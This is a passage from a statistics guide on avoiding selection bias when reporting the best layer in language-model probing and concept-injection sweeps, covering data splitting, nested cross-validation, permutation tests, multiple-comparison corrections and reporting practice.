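If the evaluator chooses a layer before seeing any results, the reported rate has no selection bias. All 50 trials at that layer count, and the ordinary Wilson interval is valid. However, the layer may turn out to be a poor choice.

Researchers can choose a layer or configuration based on published work on similar models, but that work should concern the same task. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then used the same kinds of direction to steer it. The best layer for steering could be much earlier than the best layer for detection, so a layer taken from a probing study may be a bad choice for an injection experiment.

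Readers also need evidence that the choice was made before the results were seen. Preregistration is best practice according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. The guide has evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and draft reports before they start work on the model. An evaluator who can't settle on one layer could register three, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the model's depth, and report all of them.

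### Choosing on one part of the data

The evaluator can instead use some of the trials to choose a layer and the rest to measure it. Any luck that led to a layer being chosen doesn't carry over to the second set of trials, so the reported rate is right on average for that layer. Splitting 50 trials in half leaves 25 for the reported rate, which then moves in steps of 4 percentage points instead of 2. The Wilson interval is also wider, at 9% to 39% for five successes in 25, compared with 11% to 33% for ten in 50.

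Splitting the data also lowers the chance of choosing the best layer. In the earlier example, one of the 15 layers has a true rate of 20% and the others 10%. The table compares three ways of using the same 750 trials in this example, with ties broken at random.

| Design | Chance of choosing the better layer | Average true rate of the chosen layer | Average reported rate | Trials behind the reported rate |
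|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per layer, used for both purposes | 63% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 50 |
| 25 per layer to choose, 25 to report | 43% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 25 |
| 40 per layer to choose, then 150 new trials at the winner | 56% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 150 |

The even split wastes most of its second half because it runs 25 trials on each of the 14 layers that were not chosen. Once trials at all the layers have been used to choose one, only that layer needs more trials for reporting. The last design is better than the even split on every measure, and anyone who can still run the model can use it. If the sweep is already finished, 100 new trials at the chosen layer would increase the total number of trials by only 13%.

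The split should normally be between items rather than between runs of the same items. If the same 50 words appear in both parts, a layer that happens to suit those words has an advantage in both, and the result may not hold for other words. The held-out part can also be used only once, because an evaluator who dislikes the result and tries another layer has used that part for selection.

According to the network's guide, tuning a test on the data used for the final result is among the most common and consequential mistakes in measuring what a model can do. The guide recommends three separate sets: two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. On a 50-word test, that would leave 10 to 15 words for the final result, so each word would change the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The guide calls these shares a rule of thumb and says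 the absolute size of the sets matters more. For a small sweep, it makes more sense to decide first how precise the reported rate has to be, then reserve enough items to reach that precision.

A separate data set can't correct every upward bias. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no method could do better than random assignment. A common evaluation method, which predicts each person's outcome with a statistical model, still estimated employment gains of about 60%. They show that splitting the data doesn't reliably prevent this, because the assignment rule can still favor assignments whose outcomes the model overestimates. Splitting does remove the bias when someone chooses from a short list of options and measures each one directly. A layer sweep normally works this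 way, but it wouldn't if a researcher used a predictive model to pick a different layer for each concept and then estimated the success rate from another model's predictions instead of running the injections.

### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation lets every item serve both purposes, though never at the same time. With 50 words and 15 layers, it works as follows:

1. Divide the words at random into five groups of ten.
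2. Set one group aside and find the layer with the highest rate on the other 40 words.
3. Record that layer's results on the ten words set aside.
4. Repeat for the other four groups, then combine the 50 recorded results.

This requires no new trials for an injection sweep, because every word has already been tested at every layer. In the example with one better layer, the estimate would average 15.6%. That is slightly below the 16.3% that the evaluator would get on average by choosing with all 50 words, because each choice uses only 40.

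Probes need a second round of cross-validation inside the first, which is why the method is called *nested*. The researcher has to train a probe at each layer before comparing layers, and can't compare them on the examples used for training. Within each set of four groups, the researcher trains on three and scores on the fourth, in rotation, to find the best layer. The researcher then trains a probe at that layer on all four groups and tests it on the fifth group. With 15 layers, this takes 5 × 4 × 15 = 300 probes to choose the layers and five more to measure the result. Linear probes train quickly once the activations are saved, so the extra computation is usually small.

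The result measures the procedure "sweep 15 layers and take the best" rather than any single layer, and the chosen layer may well differ across the five rounds. If the chosen layers are 20, 21, 20, 22 and 20, the peak is probably real. If they are 4, 20, 31, 9 and 50, the sweep hasn't found a best layer, and naming one would be misleading. The interval is only approximate because the five choices use overlapping data, so their results aren't fully independent.

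Bajwa and Poesio chose their detection layer by cross-validated AUROC and based their conclusions on datasets of a different kind from the training data. This is a harder test than using held-out examples from the same source, because a probe may have learned a quirk of that source. One deception set had only 54 examples, so they added another with 742. If the examples were independent, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.06 on the small set and 0.02 on the large one.

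### A permutation test on the maximum

Sometimes the claim is only that an effect exists at some layer. A permutation test can then use all the data, provided that it repeats the selection as well as the measurement. For a probe that separates true statements from false ones, the steps are:

1. Run the sweep with the real labels and record the highest AUROC over all layers.
2. Shuffle the labels "true" and "false" among the statements, using the same shuffle at every layer.
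3. Train and score the probes at every layer again, and record the highest AUROC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 999 times.
5. If the shuffled sweeps matched or beat the real maximum b times, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000.

Each shuffled sweep shows how high the best of 15 layers can score by chance. A researcher who shuffles the labels only at the winning layer doesn't account for having picked the best of 15, and gets a p-value that is far too low.

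Applying the same shuffle to every layer preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the test isn't stricter than necessary. Suppose the chance of success is 10% at every layer. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a layer fixed in advance would need 10 successes in 50, while the best of 15 independent layers would need 12. If all 15 layers always gave identical results, 10 would again be enough. With the permutation test, researchers can get the right threshold without knowing how similar the layers are.

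The shuffles must also match how the data were collected. Bajwa and Poesio's 54-example set consists of 27 scenarios, each in an honest and a deceptive version. For each scenario, a fair shuffle either swaps the two labels or leaves them alone, which still allows about 134 million labellings.

In a concept-injection experiment, the researcher can shuffle which injected word each reply is scored against. If the best layer's replies match their own injected words much more often than the shuffled ones, the injections affected what the model named. This doesn't show that the model noticed the injections, since an injected vector may simply make its own word more likely to appear.

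The sweep above takes nearly 15,000 (999 × 15) rounds of probe training, but no new runs of the language model. The test's main drawback is that it does not estimate the size of the effect. The peak rate can be several points too high even when the p-value is 0.001.

### Simultaneous intervals and Holm's correction

*Simultaneous* 95% intervals are wide enough that, in 95% of sweeps, every layer's interval contains its true rate. The best layer's interval is therefore valid however the evaluator chose that layer. The Šidák method raises the confidence level of each interval to 0.95^(1/m) for m layers. With 15 layers that is 99.66%, so 2.93 replaces 1.96 in the Wilson formula. For ten successes in 50, the interval grows from 11–33% to 8–40% and now includes a true rate of 10%.

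This method needs no extra data and almost no extra work, but it makes the interval nearly 50% wider. It also leaves the headline figure at 20%, which is still too high on average. The method is exact for independent layers, but for similar ones the interval is usually wider than necessary.

*Holm's correction* serves the same purpose for p-values and yields at least as many significant results as the Bonferroni correction. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Suppose the three smallest of 15 p-values are 0.001, 0.0035 and 0.004. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0033 for all of them, so only the first is significant. Holm's threshold is 0.0036 for the second, which is therefore also significant, and 0.0038 for the third, which is not.

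Comparing every configuration with every other is much more demanding. In Arawjo's example, eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations and 780 pairs. With a Bonferroni correction and 30 items, a sign test could separate two combinations only if one won at least 15 items and lost none. Arawjo considers such corrections too strict when all the combinations are tested on the same items. Evalstats instead uses Shaffer's procedure, which accounts for the logical links between pairwise comparisons, or the Romano-Wolf procedure, which estimates the correlations by resampling. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf only for 30 or more items, because it is unstable on smaller samples.

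### Corrected estimates for winners

Statisticians have also looked for ways to keep all the data and subtract the bias afterwards. A method by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey finds the true rates that fit the winner's score, given that it won. The closer the runner-up, the further the estimate can fall below the winner's score. Suppose the best layer scores 20% on 50 trials and the second-best scores 18%. If the best layer's true rate were about 10%, then under a normal approximation half of its scores above 18% would also exceed 20%, so a simple version of the conditional estimate is about 10%. If the second-best layer had scored only 10%, the same calculation would give 19.7%.

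The conditional interval can become extremely wide when the top options are nearly tied, so the three statisticians proposed a hybrid method that limits its width. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared such corrections in simulations of experiments that pick the best of several options. They found the hybrid intervals stable but wider than necessary.

Their more important finding is that the right correction depends on the evaluator's purpose. An evaluator may want to know how well the chosen option will perform, how far its score lies from the true rate of the best option, or which option to use. For deciding which option to use, Berman and colleagues recommend the uncorrected scores, because they are based on all the data. For estimating the chosen option's performance, *cross-fitting* did best when the options were equal or nearly so, and no correction was needed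 when they differed a great deal. In cross-fitting, the evaluator chooses an option using one part of the data and measures it on the other, then swaps the parts and averages the results.

They measured each difference in units of the standard deviation of a single observation. If the weaker layer's true rate is 10%, the better layer's rate is about 17% for their "small" difference of 0.2 and about 43% for their "large" difference of 0.8. With enough trials, even a small difference becomes easy to see.

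Corrections reduce bias but add random error, which can outweigh the benefit. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) of the reported rate when every layer has a true rate of 10% and 50 trials.

| Method | Best of 2 layers | Best of 15 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Choose on 25 trials, report on 25 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Cross-fitting with two halves | 4.9 points | 4.8 points |

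With two layers, the uncorrected score is biased by 2.4 points but is still closer to the true value on average than either alternative. With 15 layers, it is the least accurate of the three. Correcting for a choice between two prompts may therefore make the estimate less accurate, whereas a sweep over all of a model's layers needs a correction.

The extra error matters most when a developer wants to know whether the winner beats an existing default. Berman and colleagues warn that a corrected estimate can be too noisy to tell. For intervals, they propose a new method based on empirical likelihood, which had the right coverage in all their simulations and depended less on tuning than resampling did.

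### Reporting without naming a winner

Many papers don't need to report a best layer. A plot of the rate at every layer, with the number of successes and trials at each, lets readers see whether the peak is broad or a single point, and lets them apply any of the corrections above.

The median over layers is a useful summary because a few layers that score high by chance hardly affect it. But like the average, it can hide an effect that occurs at only a few layers.

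The minimum rate across layers is biased downward, unlike the maximum, which is biased upward. If 15 layers all have a true rate of 10%, the lowest measured rate averages 3.4%. A high minimum is therefore strong evidence that an effect doesn't depend on the choice of layer. A researcher who claims an effect at *every* layer doesn't need to correct for the number of layers, because failure at any one layer would defeat the claim.

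Evalstats sorts conditions into *rank bands*, groups whose members can't be separated with the available data. Its summary might list a model as "tied with Gemma as best" rather than first. In small sweeps, the top band can be very wide. Suppose the best of 15 layers detects 10 of 50 words. A sign test with a Bonferroni correction for all 105 pairs of layers couldn't separate it even from a layer that detected none, because ten wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.002, above the corrected threshold of 0.0005. Layers in the same band may still differ in quality, but there are too few data to rank them.

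In 2019, Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of settings tried, to show how much a result depends on the amount of searching. Suppose five settings score 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 20%. Trying one at random would give 9.6% on average. The best of two would average 13.2%, the best of three 15.8%, and the best of all five is 20%. If one team tried five settings and another tried 50, they can compare their expected best scores at five. Unlike a single best score, the curve shows the search effort, but it doesn't remove selection bias, because each of the five scores is still affected by luck.

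### Which method suits which claim

For an exploratory search, it is enough to report the full curve with its counts. The purpose of the search is to decide where to look next, and a correction that widens every interval would mainly hide promising layers. The text should describe the peak as a candidate, and any later paper should test it on new trials.

If the layer was fixed in advance, an ordinary comparison with control trials is enough to test whether an effect exists. If the layer was chosen by searching over several, the test needs to account for that search. The permutation test on the maximum is the best choice here because it uses all the data and adjusts to the similarity between layers. If the paper also reports the size of the effect, it should estimate that size from new trials or by cross-validation.

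Comparisons between models are the hardest case, because selection can favour one model over another. The network's guide says that scoring must be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. In that case, a fair comparison gives every model the same number of settings and the same selection rule, then compares the chosen settings on new items shared by all the models, which allows a paired test. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods for predicting what a neural network was trained on from its weights, and chooses each method's best layer by its accuracy on validation data. The paper says in one sentence that the competing methods had the same chance of getting a favourable layer.

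### What the guidelines ask for

Most benchmark papers do much less than this. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 of them, in which only 16% reported any statistics.

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is the US government's voluntary guidance on choosing and running benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results. Its initial public draft recommends that evaluators report standard errors or confidence intervals and qualify their claims, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST announced the draft on January 30, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments open until March 31. The international network's guide of July 2026 builds on the document and still links to that draft.

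The NIST centre responsible has since changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November it released a draft on a different kind of evaluation, which measures how much a model helps people carry out a task. Comments are open until February 22, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

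The network's guide recommends using separate data for tuning and recording which settings the evaluators tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final one. It also recommends reporting standard errors or intervals with the results, but it doesn't cover how to interpret them, so it doesn't explain how an interval should account for a sweep.

### A reporting list

A reader can check a best-layer result if the paper gives:

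- the number of successes and trials (k and n) for every configuration, including control trials
- how many trials the evaluators excluded from each configuration, and on what grounds
- every setting they tried, including those they abandoned early
- the rule for choosing the reported setting, and when they adopted it
- the data behind that choice, and whether any of it also supplied the reported rate
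- the method and confidence level of the interval, and any correction for the number of settings

Most of this fits in a short passage and one supplementary table. Take a typical sentence: "At the best layer, the model detected the injected concept in 20% of trials." With invented figures, a complete version might read:

"We tested 15 layers at four injection strengths, with the same 50 words in each of the 60 configurations, and counted incoherent replies as failures. Layer 40 at strength 2 had the highest rate (10 of 50). We then tested that configuration on 100 new words, and the model detected 16 of them (16%, 95% Wilson interval 10% to 24%). It reported a concept in none of 100 control trials. We excluded no trials, and the supplement gives the counts for all 60 configurations."
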